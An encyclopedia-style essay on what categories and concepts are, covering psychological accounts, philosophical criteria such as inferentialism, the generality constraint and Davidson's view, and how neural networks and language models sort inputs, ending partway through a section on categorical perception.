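# Categories and concepts in AI systems: what it takes for a machine to have them, define them and rule on them

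## What are categories and concepts?

A category is a group of things that a person, an animal or a machine treats as alike for some purpose, such as birds, chairs, even numbers or emails worth deleting. A concept is a mental representation that refers to such a group, or to a property or an individual, and that a thinker can combine with other representations to form thoughts. Philosophers have argued about concepts since Aristotle, and psychologists have run experiments on them for half a century. Early artificial intelligence researchers also studied them, because they had to give their programs knowledge in some form. Present-day AI systems sort things such as photographs and medical scans, but researchers disagree about whether any of these systems has concepts. The answer depends partly on what it means for a person to have a concept.

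The philosopher Nicholas Shea, in the 2024 entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, defines a concept as a representation that refers to things in the world and can be recombined with others in deliberate conscious thought. Someone who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying, and can use either in other thoughts. Many theorists hold that having a concept requires being able to recombine it freely in this way, a condition called the generality constraint. Concepts need not stand for categories, since people also have concepts of individuals, such as Ursula von der Leyen, and of properties, such as length.

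Shea distinguishes a concept from the information that a thinker stores about whatever the concept refers to. He calls that information the conception, a term he takes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. A child and an ornithologist can both have the concept of a bird but have very different conceptions of birds. The birds themselves make up the concept's extension, which is everything that falls under the concept, whether or not anyone has classified it.

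Saying that a thinker "picks out" birds can mean that the thinker's concept refers to birds or that the thinker judges a particular animal to be a bird, and the two are easily confused. Only the judgement can be mistaken. Someone who takes a bat for a bird at dusk still has a concept that refers to birds. Most philosophers now hold that facts outside the thinker help determine what a concept refers to.

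### Four accounts of what people store

Most of the psychology concerns conceptions, meaning what people store about a category and how they use it to decide what belongs. Psychologists have given four main answers, and two unusual animals help to distinguish them. One is the penguin, a bird that neither flies nor sings. The other comes from work published in 1989 by the developmental psychologist Frank Keil, who asked children about an animal that starts life as a skunk and comes to look and behave like a cat.

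The oldest answer is that people store a definition, a list of conditions that every member meets and nothing else does. The standard example is "bachelor", defined as an unmarried man. As Smith and Medin (1981) describe this view, people store one summary for the whole class of birds, with no separate entries for robins or for a pet canary. Suppose the definition of a bird is "an animal with a backbone and feathers". A penguin meets both conditions, so the definition correctly makes it a bird, and as much a bird as a robin. But people classify penguins as birds more slowly and less accurately than they classify robins, and a list of conditions doesn't explain the delay. How this view classifies the skunk depends on whether the definition mentions stripes or parentage, and the most damaging objection to the view is that hardly anyone can produce the definitions. According to the Stanford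 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), there are too few successful examples, and none is uncontroversial. Philosophers have been trying to repair the definition of knowledge as justified true belief since 1963 and still don't agree on a replacement.

Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch proposed in the 1970s that people store a prototype instead: a set of properties that members typically have, none of them compulsory. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) had people list the attributes of items that had already been rated for typicality. The most typical members shared the most attributes with fellow members and the fewest with members of other categories. On this account, people classify a penguin as a bird because it has enough of the typical properties, and they do so slowly because it lacks some of the most common ones. The account gives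 the wrong answer for a skunk with the look and habits of a cat. The animal matches the cat prototype, yet children reliably say it is still a skunk. Most adults likewise say that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. Prototypes seem to explain quick judgements better than considered ones.

Exemplar accounts do without the summary. They hold that people remember particular members they have met and compare a new item with each of them. Exemplar models usually let one very close match count for more than several middling ones. In the model that Medin and Schaffer published in 1978, for example, the similarities on each feature are multiplied together. Imagine a person who remembers a robin, a sparrow and an emperor penguin, and has noted whether each has feathers, flies, is small and sings. In this example, a match leaves the score unchanged and a mismatch multiplies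 it by 0.2. A king penguin matches the emperor penguin on all four features, which scores 1, and differs from the robin and the sparrow on three, which scores 0.008 each (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Its total is 1.016. A swift has feathers, flies and is small but does not sing, so it scores 0.2 against the robin, 0.2 against the sparrow and 0.04 against the penguin, for a total of 0.44. The king penguin scores higher, although the swift is closer to the average of the three remembered birds, and a prototype model would reverse the ranking. Exemplar accounts handle the skunk no better than prototype accounts do, because the altered animal looks like the cats in memory.

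The children seem to use a small theory. They assume that skunks share some hidden property that causes the stripes and the smell, and that a change of appearance does not affect this property. Someone who knows that penguins descend from flying ancestors can likewise explain why they don't fly, whereas a prototype model can only count flightlessness as evidence against their being birds. Reasoning from causes also works for categories where resemblance is little help. Löhr (2023), in *Are concepts a natural kind?*, repeats an example from the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin, in which a guest at a party jumps into the swimming pool fully dressed and the others conclude that she is drunk. They conclude this because drunkenness best explains what she did, not because they compared her with a stored picture of drunk people.

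A problem for the theory account is that if a concept's content depends on a whole theory, and no two people hold quite the same theory, it is hard to see how two people could share a concept. Shea's distinction between concepts and conceptions eases this problem, because the theories then belong to the conceptions, which can differ between people.

Few psychologists now expect prototypes, exemplars or theories alone to explain how people categorize. All three play some part, and the same person uses different ones at different times. People seem to rely more on theories when they reason out loud, and more on exemplars when a category is unfamiliar.

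### Typicality and degrees of membership

*Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) distinguishes typicality, which is how representative an item is of its category, from degree of membership, which runs from 0 for clear non-members to 1 for clear members. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, but both have a membership score of 1. The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith had concluded from such cases that the two measures must depend on different mental processes.

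Hampton disagrees. In his threshold model, typicality and membership both depend on how similar an item is to what the person has stored, but in different ways. Typicality keeps rising with similarity, while membership stays at 0 until similarity reaches a borderline region, then rises and levels off at 1. The robin and the penguin both have a membership of 1. Hampton tested the model on judgements of 482 items in 17 categories, using the proportion of people who answered "yes, it belongs" as the degree of membership, and an S-shaped curve fitted the data well.

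The judgements came from McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, who tested undergraduates at Princeton and concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries. A split vote would not be enough to show this, because thirty people might each draw a sharp line in a slightly different place. It is more telling that individuals waver. According to the forum post *Concepts Don’t Work That Way*, McCloskey and Glucksberg's participants changed their minds on 22% of the intermediate items, such as whether an olive is a fruit or curtains are furniture, and on under 3% of the clear ones. (A philosopher who believes that the boundary is sharp but hidden can accept these figures too, as a measure of people's ignorance.)

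Typicality ratings are poor evidence that a category has blurred boundaries. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, collected ratings for categories with exact definitions, including odd numbers and plane geometry figures. People graded members of these categories too, rating some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though every whole number is either odd or not. A researcher who finds graded typicality in a person or a machine therefore still has to find out separately whether the category has a sharp boundary.

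### Machery's case against "concept"

In *Précis of Doing without Concepts* (2009), the philosopher Edouard Machery draws the more radical conclusion that, because people store such varied things, psychologists should probably drop the term "concept" and speak of prototypes, exemplars and theories instead. He takes psychologists to mean by "concept" a body of information about something that a person keeps in long-term memory and retrieves by default when categorising it, reasoning about it or understanding talk of it. Prototypes, exemplars and theories all fit that description but, he argues, have little else in common. They hold different sorts of knowledge (statistics, records of individuals and causes, respectively), people often use them in different processes, and people probably acquire them differently too. Machery holds that a scientific term should name a natural kind, a class whose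 members share many properties that scientists can discover, and that "concept" does not name one.

Machery argues that the three are not parts of a single concept, because parts of one concept should not produce contradictory judgments that the thinker treats as equally authoritative. Some evidence suggests that the three do produce such judgments. Machery and a colleague, Seppälä, showed people pairs of sentences such as "In a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "In a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit". Between 20% and 80% of participants, depending on the pair, accepted both. Perhaps a theory of tomatoes prompts one answer and a prototype the other. But the words "in a sense" probably make it easier to accept both sentences, and Machery allows for other explanations.

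Löhr disputes the argument's first premise, arguing that concepts need not be fixed packages of information that people retrieve by default. When the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou asked the same people for typicality ratings on two occasions, the two sets correlated at about 0.8. Machery reads this as a sign of something stable in memory, while Barsalou took the variation in such data to mean that people assemble a concept afresh for each task. In *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, a commentary on Machery's précis, Weiskopf (2010) grants that the evidence points to several kinds of concept but doesn't see this as a reason to give up the word "concept".

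Shea's reply uses the distinction between concept and conception. Machery has shown that conceptions vary in kind, but a single representation can give a thinker access to a varied store of information. Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, compares the concept to a label in working memory, which holds the few things a person is thinking about at the moment. People use the label to call up images, facts or feelings as the task requires. Shea cites the effects of brain damage as support. Patients with semantic dementia lose the information itself, so they cannot name a cup in a picture or explain what to do with it. Patients with semantic aphasia keep much of the information but struggle to select and combine it, so they manage simple tasks but fail at complicated ones. This is good evidence that storing knowledge and handling it are different capacities, but weaker evidence that handling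 it depends on labels.

In a review of Shea's book, Machery (2026) asks what ties a label to its own store of information. Thinking about cats can lead a person to think about poetry, so Machery wants to know why mental images of cats belong to the store for the concept of a cat and knowledge of poetry does not. Without a principled answer, every label's store would contain everything the person knows. Shea needs an answer because he counts two uses of a label as the same concept when they connect to the same lasting store. But the objection is about where a conception stops, and it doesn't undermine the distinction between an element that people combine in thought and the information they consult. The disagreement is also partly about terminology, since what Machery calls a concept is roughly what Shea calls a conception. Both think conceptions are heterogeneous.

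### How a neural network sorts things

Early AI programs followed something like the definition account. Their builders stored expert knowledge as a hierarchy, for instance dividing blood vessels into veins, capillaries and arteries, and then dividing these by size and location. Otsuka (2024) notes in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* that it was hard to extract the relevant attributes from human experts. The builders of a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, do not have to write down the conditions for belonging to a category.

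A neural network is a large calculation done in layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit holds a number. When the input is a photograph, the first layer holds the brightness of every pixel. A unit in the next layer multiplies each of those numbers by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The following layer does the same with the results, and so on up to the last layer, which in an image classifier has one unit for each label. If the "penguin" unit holds the highest number, the program prints "penguin". Deep networks, which include the large language models that power chatbots, have many layers between input and output.

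At the start the weights are random and the labels worthless. Training changes the weights. The program receives a photograph together with the right label, measures how far its output fell short, and works out for every weight whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller. That rate of change is the slope of the error, and the program then adjusts each weight a little:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

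The network repeats this over many photographs. A language model does the same with text, except that the right answer is the next word or part of a word. Nobody needs to tell the network what a penguin is. Whatever conception of penguins it has lies in its weights and the numbers they produce.

A unit's activation is the number it takes on for a given input. A layer of 1,000 units produces 1,000 activations, and we can treat these as the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. Each photograph corresponds to a point in this space, and in the later layers of a well-trained classifier, the points for photographs of penguins tend to be close together.

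Psychologists had been describing similarity in much the same way. Otsuka measures the difference between two objects a and b by scoring both on a set of properties and adding up the weighted gaps:

w₁·|x₁(a) − x₁(b)| + w₂·|x₂(a) − x₂(b)| + …

A small total means a close resemblance. Otsuka groups prototypes, exemplars and the spaces of machine learning together as the similarity approach, but remains neutral on whether brains work like neural networks. A psychologist chooses the properties in advance, whereas training determines what the axes of an activation space respond to, and a single axis may not match anything a person could name. Training can also stretch or shrink the distances, so researchers look in networks for categorical perception, people's tendency to tell things apart more easily across a category boundary than within it.

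A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and it often corresponds to a direction in activation space. In a toy layer of two units, for example, the direction (0.8, 0.6) might stand for feathers. Multiplying an input's two activations by the matching coordinates of that direction and adding the results gives how much of the feature the input has. An input with activations (3, 1) gives 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3, a strong signal of feathers, while one with activations (0.5, 0) gives only 0.4. Neither unit alone stands for feathers, so inspecting the units one at a time would miss the feature. Real layers can have thousands of units, and researchers have to discover which directions correspond to features.

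### Two senses of "discrete"

When people ask whether a machine's concepts are discrete, they may be asking about the category or about the machine.

A category has sharp membership if everything is either in it or out of it. The category of even numbers has sharp membership, but the category of tall people does not. Someone one metre in height is not tall, and an extra tenth of a millimetre cannot make the difference, but repeating that step enough times leads to the absurd conclusion that nobody is tall. On a graph, sharp membership is a sudden step from 0 to 1. Theorists of vague words have often preferred a smooth curve, according to *Vagueness* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

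For a machine, the question is whether it has a separate internal state for each concept that can be present or absent independently of the others, just as a sentence may or may not contain the word "bird". Shea's labels would be states of this kind. He contrasts them with the high-dimensional spaces where he thinks brains hold much of the information that the labels call up.

A system can sort things into sharply bounded categories without having a separate internal state for each category. An old-fashioned thermostat divides temperatures cleanly into two groups, although its metal strip bends continuously. An image classifier looks similar, at least from outside. Its activations vary continuously, but it gives every photograph exactly one label by choosing the highest output. The label "penguin" is therefore no evidence that the network has a separate penguin state. A separate state can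 also represent a category that has no sharp boundary. The word "bald", for example, is a separate item in any sentence that contains it, but there is no sharp line between bald people and everyone else. Finding a separate penguin state in the network would therefore not show that the network draws a sharp line around penguins.

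## What must a system do, beyond sorting things, to have a concept?

Responding differently to different things can't be enough for having a concept. Almost everything does that, so almost everything would have concepts. The philosopher Robert Brandom (2018) shows this in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* with the example of iron, which rusts in damp air and not in dry air. Iron sorts its surroundings into two kinds in a thin sense, but nobody supposes that it has the concept of dampness.

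Brandom's harder case is a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red", as an English speaker would say, whenever it sees something red. Some philosophers exclude iron by requiring that a system be able to learn many ways of grouping things, but the parrot and every neural network meet that requirement. Brandom thinks the parrot still lacks the concept of red. To show what is missing, he imagines a wand whose handle lights up whenever it points at something "grivey". Its owner learns by trial that cats and doorknobs are grivey while dogs and microphones are not, and can soon apply the word without mistakes. But the owner has no idea what they have learned about a cat when the wand lights up.

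### Knowing what follows

Following an earlier philosopher, Wilfrid Sellars, Brandom argues that the word "grivey" is empty because nothing follows from a thing's being grivey. He holds that "description is classification with consequences", and illustrates this with an attic full of boxes that carry red, yellow or green stickers. The stickers sort the boxes, but the person clearing out the attic learns very little from them until the owner explains that red means throw away, green means keep and yellow means undecided. After that, a red sticker describes a box as one to throw away.

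He starts from the premise that applying a concept to something means taking it to be a certain way, which commits the thinker to some conclusions and rules out others. Taking something to be red, for example, commits the thinker to its being coloured and rules out its being green all over. So a creature that can draw no conclusions from its response to a thing has not taken it to be any way at all. A concept user must therefore be able to tell, in practice, what follows from applying the concept and what would justify applying it.

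Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, adds that nobody could have just one concept, because part of grasping a concept is grasping its links to others. This doesn't require any logic. Someone who sees lightning and expects thunder relies on what lightning and thunder are, and doesn't need words such as "if" and "therefore".

Brandom denies that a label becomes a description by being learned. He also denies that it becomes one when a system can detect complicated combinations of simpler features, an ability he calls the mastery of compound labels. Most image classifiers learn to detect such combinations, so by this standard accuracy alone will never give them concepts. But their lack of feeling doesn't count against them. According to Brandom's *Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Sellars sees no essential difference for knowledge, in *Empiricism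 and the Philosophy of Mind*, between an artefact that merely responds and a creature that also feels.

Many people will find the standard too high, because it seems to exclude babies and most animals. In *What Frege asked Alex the parrot*, Nelson (2019) accepts the standard for the sake of argument and replies that a real parrot met it. The psychologist Irene Pepperberg studied Alex, an African grey, for thirty years. He could name colours and shapes, which Brandom could dismiss as labelling, but he could also answer questions about number. The logician Gottlob Frege pointed out that "how many?" has no answer until we know how many of what, since the same object may be one pack or fifty-two cards. To say how many red things were on a tray, Alex had to connect a number with the category he was counting.

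Pepperberg's parrot Alex gave the right number for sets of up to six objects 78.9% of the time. When she showed him what was under one cup and then under another, he gave the right total in 84.3% of first trials. Some children can answer "how many marbles?" but can't hand over the number of marbles someone asks for, so they can apply a number word to a set without being able to use the word to produce one. In the most telling test, Alex had to start from the number and find the set. Pepperberg showed him a mixed tray and asked questions such as "what colour is six?". Without training on this task, he was right 87.9% of the time and made no mistakes in his first ten trials. When she asked what colour five was and no set on the tray had five members, he began to answer "none".

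These results show that Alex could use a number word in more than one way, which Brandom's imaginary parrot can't do with "red", but they don't quite show that Alex had concepts in Brandom's sense. A few lines of code, given a list of the objects on the tray, could pick out the red ones, count them and answer Pepperberg's questions in both directions. Either that code has concepts or a handful of inferences isn't enough. Requiring every inference would be absurd, because nobody knows everything that follows from something being red, and Brandom accepts that conceptual ability isn't all or nothing. But no one has found a principled number in between. It seems better to say that a parrot, a toddler and a chemist grasp a concept to different degrees.

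Brandom's view also shares a problem with the theory account of concepts. Changing one link between concepts could alter every meaning in the system. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) notes this problem in discussing a closely related view.

### Free recombination

The British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint in 1982. He reasoned that someone who thinks that Ann is happy and that Tom is happy uses one ability in both thoughts, namely knowing what it is for a person to be happy. Someone who thinks that Ann is happy and that Ann is tall uses the ability to think about Ann in both. If every such thought combines two separate abilities, a thinker who has those abilities can combine them in other ways. So anyone who can think that Ann is happy and that Tom is tall can also think that Ann is tall and that Tom is happy.

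A person who can think about 20 people and 30 properties can combine those 50 abilities to form 20 × 30 = 600 thoughts. A system with 600 unrelated signals, one for each fact, could report the same facts, but it would have no concept of any of those people. Brandom's parrot, which has only a single signal for red, similarly can't think that the ball was red yesterday or wonder whether the next one will be.

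Philosophers disagree about how much recombination the constraint should require. Evans limited it to combinations that make sense, so a person could have the concepts of Julius Caesar and of a prime number without being able to think that Caesar is a prime number. Elisabeth Camp argues for dropping this limit, so that a thinker should be able to entertain any grammatical combination of their concepts. The sentence about Caesar is absurd, but a competent reader can still work out what would follow from it, such as that Caesar is greater than one. People use the same skill to understand metaphors, such as Macbeth's remark that life is a walking shadow.

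In later work Camp weakened the condition by requiring the thinker to manage only many of the combinations, but added that the thinker must be able to do so when the things they are thinking about are not in front of them. *The Generality of Particular Thought* also defends a weaker version, after rejecting two arguments for the strong one.

The choice of reading affects which animals count as having concepts. A honeybee's dance can pair any of many directions with any of many distances, but it can't combine either with anything else. A monkey might keep track of which member of every pair in its troop outranks the other, yet be unable to apply the idea of rank outside the troop. On the strong reading, neither animal has concepts. That seems too harsh on the monkey, which has a general grasp of rank within the part of its life where rank matters.

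A more serious objection is that recombination is too easy. A spreadsheet with a column headed "happy" will accept a tick beside any name, and a simple program can combine any noun with any verb. Evans's argument was about the abilities to think about Ann and about happiness, which neither the spreadsheet nor the program has. Even in people, free recombination of words is weak evidence about thought. Salje (2019), in *Talking Our Way to Systematicity*, tries three versions of a principle for inferring unlimited recombination in thought from unlimited recombination of words, and finds none that works. The constraint is therefore more useful for showing that a system lacks a concept than for showing that it has one.

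### A grasp of error

The American philosopher Donald Davidson set a much higher bar in his 1982 essay *Rational Animals*. He argued about belief in the first place, but the argument extends to concepts, because to apply a concept is to believe something about a thing. It has three premises:

1. To apply a concept, as opposed to merely reacting, a creature must have beliefs.
2. To have beliefs, it must have the idea of a belief, which includes the idea that a belief can be false.
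3. Only a creature that communicates in a language can have that idea.

It follows that animals without language have no concepts, however skilfully they tell things apart.

Davidson supported the second premise with the example of surprise. Suppose a man believes there is a coin in his pocket, turns the pocket out and finds nothing. He is surprised because he notices a contrast between what he believed and what is true. A loud noise can startle an animal without the animal noticing any such contrast. For the third premise, Davidson suggested that people get the idea of an objective world by talking with others about things they share. He admitted that he could not show this was the only way.

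The second premise looks like the weakest. A dog that barks up one tree while the cat sits in another has made a mistake, and it will run to the other tree when the cat moves. It can apparently do both without thinking about its own state of mind. Three-year-olds usually fail when asked to predict what someone with a false belief will do, yet few people would deny that they have concepts of dogs and cups. Many current theories of mental representation require that a system be able to make mistakes, but not that it understand that it can. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog with a brain state whose function is to detect flies, but which a bee occasionally sets off. On these theories, the state is then in error even if the frog could never find out.

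A reasonable position would require more than the frog's sorting but less than Davidson does. A creature might treat its classifications as open to correction, by checking doubtful cases and dropping a verdict when later evidence contradicts it, without having any general idea of truth. That would distinguish a careful animal from the wand, which gives no sign of when to doubt it, and it wouldn't require language.

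### Labels that call on specialised systems

Shea's account of concepts as labels in working memory combines reasoning from the form of a sentence with reasoning from images and memories, which the other proposals keep separate. The philosopher Sarah Fisher, in *Distinctively Human*, a commentary on his book, explains this with the concept of lavender. From the premise that lavender is a purple plant, a person can infer that some plants are purple using only the form of the sentence, even if they don't know what purple looks like. But when deciding whether to plant lavender by the front door, they may picture how it would look there, imagine the sound of bees and recall that it grows well facing south. These images and memories can lead straight to a decision without first being put into sentences.

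Shea bases his case on the observation that people do both kinds of thinking in a single train of thought. They combine ideas in new ways, as words allow, and then use specialised systems for vision, movement and emotion to work out what the combination would be like. This requires something that can combine freely, like a word, and also activate those systems. Shea holds that concepts do this, and calls them "plug and play" devices.

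Shea argues that drawing on specialised systems helps with the frame problem, which is how to find what is relevant to a question without searching through everything one knows. These systems have already learned what tends to matter, so imagining lavender by the door brings bees to mind but not the history of the word. In his review of Shea's book, Machery replies that similarity and relevance are different. For each new question, thinkers would have to adjust what their specialised systems treat as similar, and choosing the right adjustment already requires a sense of what is relevant.

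Machery also sees a conflict between the two jobs Shea gives concepts. Reasoning by form needs elements that a process can recognise as the same, as a reader recognises a repeated word. But Shea identifies labels by the stores they connect to, not by their form. One possible answer is that labels keep the same form within one episode of reasoning but not between episodes. Machery then wonders why they should not keep it between episodes too.

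The account faces a simpler difficulty if it is taken as a requirement on every possible concept user. Someone who has never seen or smelled lavender can still think about it, and a mathematician's concept of a prime number depends little on the senses. Babies, by contrast, have rich sensory systems but perhaps do little deliberate recombination. Shea's argument shows at most how adult human thinking works, and he doesn't claim that everything with concepts must think that way.

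### A thermostat, an image classifier and a language model

A thermostat meets none of the four conditions. It turns on the heating when it detects cold, but it can't use "it is cold" as a reason for anything else. It has nothing it could combine into the thought that yesterday was colder. If someone holds a candle under it, it switches the heating off without registering the mistake. It also has no stored information for a label to call up.

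An image classifier does better in only some respects. If it has labels for both "penguin" and "bird" but gives each photograph only one, it treats "penguin" as ruling out "bird", although every penguin is a bird. Inside the network, a feature such as feathers may contribute to many labels, which is a kind of reuse. But the network can't use the idea of a penguin without a photograph, or combine it with the idea of yesterday. Once training ends, the classifier usually has no way to detect its mistakes. It has a rich, specialised system for vision but nothing that can put that system to new uses.

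A current language model can explain that a scarlet thing is red and can't be green all over. It can also use a concept without applying it to anything, as in "if the light is red, the cars must stop," which doesn't assert that the light is red. Brandom regards the ability to separate a content from the act of asserting it as a more advanced kind of concept use. A language model can handle a far wider range of inferences than Alex could.

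Inferentialists have resisted the conclusion that a language model therefore has concepts. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons*, argues that language models conform to regularities in the way people talk but don't follow rules, and that they lack the normative standing that understanding requires. For Brandom, someone who makes a claim takes on a commitment, and others may hold them to it and ask for reasons. A model can give reasons and withdraw a claim when challenged, but it is unclear whether it owes anyone an answer. This is an objection to the idea that models make assertions. It gives less reason to think that they lack the ability the parrot lacked, which was to distinguish what follows from what.

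Models sometimes define a concept correctly and then misapply it. Such mistakes are also evidence, because Brandom's standard requires knowing when to apply a concept as well as what follows from applying it. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) warn against treating poor performance as proof that a system has no mind, since children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. They are right that errors don't settle the general question, but a particular error can still show that a particular ability is missing, as with the children who could count marbles but not hand them over.

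Fluent new sentences are weak evidence that a model can recombine concepts, because the trillions of words in its training text may include something similar. Researchers therefore train small models on artificial languages and hold some combinations back for the test. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers, the design behind most language models, scored almost perfectly when a familiar word appeared in a new place in a familiar structure. The same models failed almost completely when the structure itself was new, for example when phrases were nested more deeply than any in training. Later researchers traced much of that failure to accidental features of how the tests encoded meaning, and the models did significantly better without them.

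Work on the inside of language models gives more direct evidence. Suppose a model reads that Ann lives in Paris and Tom lives in Rome. It has to keep track of who lives where, and researchers have found that on some tasks of this sort a model does so by adding a shared tag to the activations for each pair:

Ann + tag 1, Paris + tag 1
Tom + tag 2, Rome + tag 2

Swapping the two cities' tags would make the model represent Ann as living in Rome, without otherwise changing its representations of the people and cities. This is close to what Evans's argument requires, since the same elements enter into different thoughts. But the finding covers a narrow set of tasks and doesn't show that everything a model represents has parts that recombine as freely.

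Davidson's condition is the hardest to test. A language model can discuss false beliefs at length, but its training text is full of such discussion, so the internal evidence is again more informative. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) cites research that points to internal features that track how confident a model is in what it knows about a person or thing, or in its answer to a question. Agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks in steps, also run the code they have written and revise it when it fails. In both cases the system treats a verdict as open to correction, which a thermostat never does. It is still unclear whether any model has Davidson's general idea of a world that is a certain way whatever anyone believes, but it is also unclear whether three-year-olds have it.

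### Fisher and Shea on language models

Fisher uses Shea's account to argue that language models have no concepts. She takes "plug-and-playability" to be a test of whether something really has a concept, and she thinks language models fail it for two reasons. They can't simulate seeing, smelling or picking lavender, because they can't do any of these things. They also seem to have no long-term memory for knowledge about lavender, because they generate a probable continuation of the text afresh each time. She leaves open whether they can reason abstractly, and adds that their inner workings are still a black box.

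In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea agrees that current systems don't think in the combined way he describes in people, but he does not conclude that they have no concepts. He treats "concept" as a theoretical term that can have several definitions. A demanding definition would require everything he finds in human deliberation, such as working memory, rich stores of varied information and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. A much weaker one would require only general-purpose combination, and would cover young children, computational systems and perhaps some animals. He recommends that people who use the term say which set of abilities they mean and what those abilities explain.

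He also doubts that the sensory premise is as secure as it looks. If a model learns from text alone which colours resemble which, it may already have a specialised representation of colour in which it could run simulations. He thinks adding pictures, video or a robot's controls might supply more of what is missing.

Some of Fisher's premises no longer hold. Leading models now take images as well as text, so they don't process only linguistic form, and some of the models she names could already take images. Agents act on computers, look at the resulting screen and choose their next action accordingly. This gives them a loop between perception and action, though they interact with screens far more than with physical surroundings, and they still lack a sense of smell.

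Memory tools let a model save notes and consult them weeks later. This partly answers her point about memory, but the model reads these notes as it reads any other text, so they are more like a diary than a store that a label calls up. Her premise was doubtful even without memory tools, because what a model learns in training stays in its weights, and it can produce each answer afresh and still draw on what is stored there.

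The premise about simulation is the one that image input does not refute. A model that recognises lavender in a photograph may still be unable to picture it beside a door when someone asks in words. To find out, researchers have to examine the model's internal workings, which are less opaque than Fisher suggests. Beckmann and Queloz describe a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet by Adly Templeton and colleagues, who used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. One entry, or feature, became active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and for pictures of it. It reached its highest values only when the bridge was present, which suggests that it wasn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general.

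The researchers then tested whether the feature did anything. When they forced it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model stopped saying that it had none and declared that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model has something that works like a concept: a single internal state that links the many guises of one thing and that the model uses in producing its answers. (Whether the state refers to the bridge itself is a further question. The philosopher Patrick Butlin, for one, has argued that learning to predict text is the wrong kind of training to give internal states the job of tracking the world.)

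This is good evidence against the view that a language model handles each phrase about the bridge separately. It is weaker evidence that the model has a label in Shea's sense. Such a label would need a state that words and pictures share, but the experiment didn't test whether the model can use the word to recall what the bridge looks like and then reason from that. Forcing a feature far beyond its normal range also shows more about what the feature can do than about what it ordinarily does.

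Beckmann and Queloz's "functional analogue" of a concept is thus a fairly undemanding notion. Shea does not object to such notions, and neither does Brandom, who is content for others to call mere labels concepts so as not to exclude animals, infants or some complex programs. But he insists that they must not then credit the user of a label with inferences that only a description supports. Someone who calls the Golden Gate feature a concept because it responds to the bridge in words and pictures must still test whether the model can use it to infer, for example, that a person standing on the bridge is not in Paris.

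## How does training divide inputs into categories?

Brightening a photograph slightly also shifts an image classifier's activations slightly, and the label usually stays the same. As small changes to an image add up, one more eventually switches the label, for example from "4" to "9". Training determines where the label switches, and it also changes how the network represents the inputs on either side of that boundary.

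### From scores to a label

Suppose a network sorts pictures of handwritten digits into 4s and 9s. Its score for each label is a weighted sum of the activations in the last layer before the output, plus a fixed number called a bias. It outputs the label with the higher score. Most classifiers also turn the scores into probabilities, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of the results. If "4" scores 2 and "9" scores 1, the results are 7.39 and 2.72, which give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The network outputs "4", as it would if the probability of "4" were 0.51 or 0.99, so you can't tell from the label alone how close the decision was.

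The decision boundary is the set of inputs for which the two highest scores are equal. In the activation space of the last layer, this boundary is flat, like a straight line on a sheet of paper, because each score is a weighted sum. In the space of the pictures themselves, it can bend in complicated ways because the earlier layers transform the pictures. The network doesn't store the boundary separately, since all the weights together determine it.

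Training moves the boundary by changing those weights. The usual measure of error, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right label. A probability of 0.73 for the right label gives an error of 0.31, and 0.99 gives 0.01. If many people write an ambiguous squiggle and 70% of them mean a 4, the output that minimizes the average error is 0.7 for "4". The 0.7 measures uncertainty about which digit a writer meant. It doesn't mean that the squiggle is 70% a member of the category, since each writer meant a single digit.

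### Labels, clusters and next words

In the digit example, people chose the categories and labelled every training picture. Training could only set the boundary between the labels.

Clustering algorithms work without labels. In k-means, a common method, a researcher chooses the number of groups, k, and how to measure distance. The algorithm places k centres among the data points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the centres barely move. It returns k groups whether or not the data contain any. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, used k-means to sort the vocabulary of language models into ten groups according to the activations that preceded each word. The groups only partly matched parts of speech. They were only 1.1 to 1.75 times as well separated as groups found in random points with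 the same overall spread and no linguistic structure, although Abrahao considers this a strict comparison that probably understates what the models had learned.

Next-word prediction lies between these two methods. The next word in the text serves as the label, so a language model is in effect a classifier with tens of thousands of categories. Nobody labels words as nouns or as names of tools, but such groupings would help with the task. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Mary broke the", where the next word probably names something rigid, inanimate and of medium size. A model that groups words in this way can make reasonable predictions in sentences that were not in its training data.

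### Categorical perception in people and networks

Psychologists first demonstrated categorical perception with speech. In 1957 Alvin Liberman and his colleagues found that English speakers could tell a "ba" from a "da" more easily than they could tell apart two versions of "ba", even when both pairs differed physically by the same amount. Later researchers found the same effect for colours between blue and green, and for pictures that gradually turn one familiar face into another, such as Kennedy's into Clinton's.

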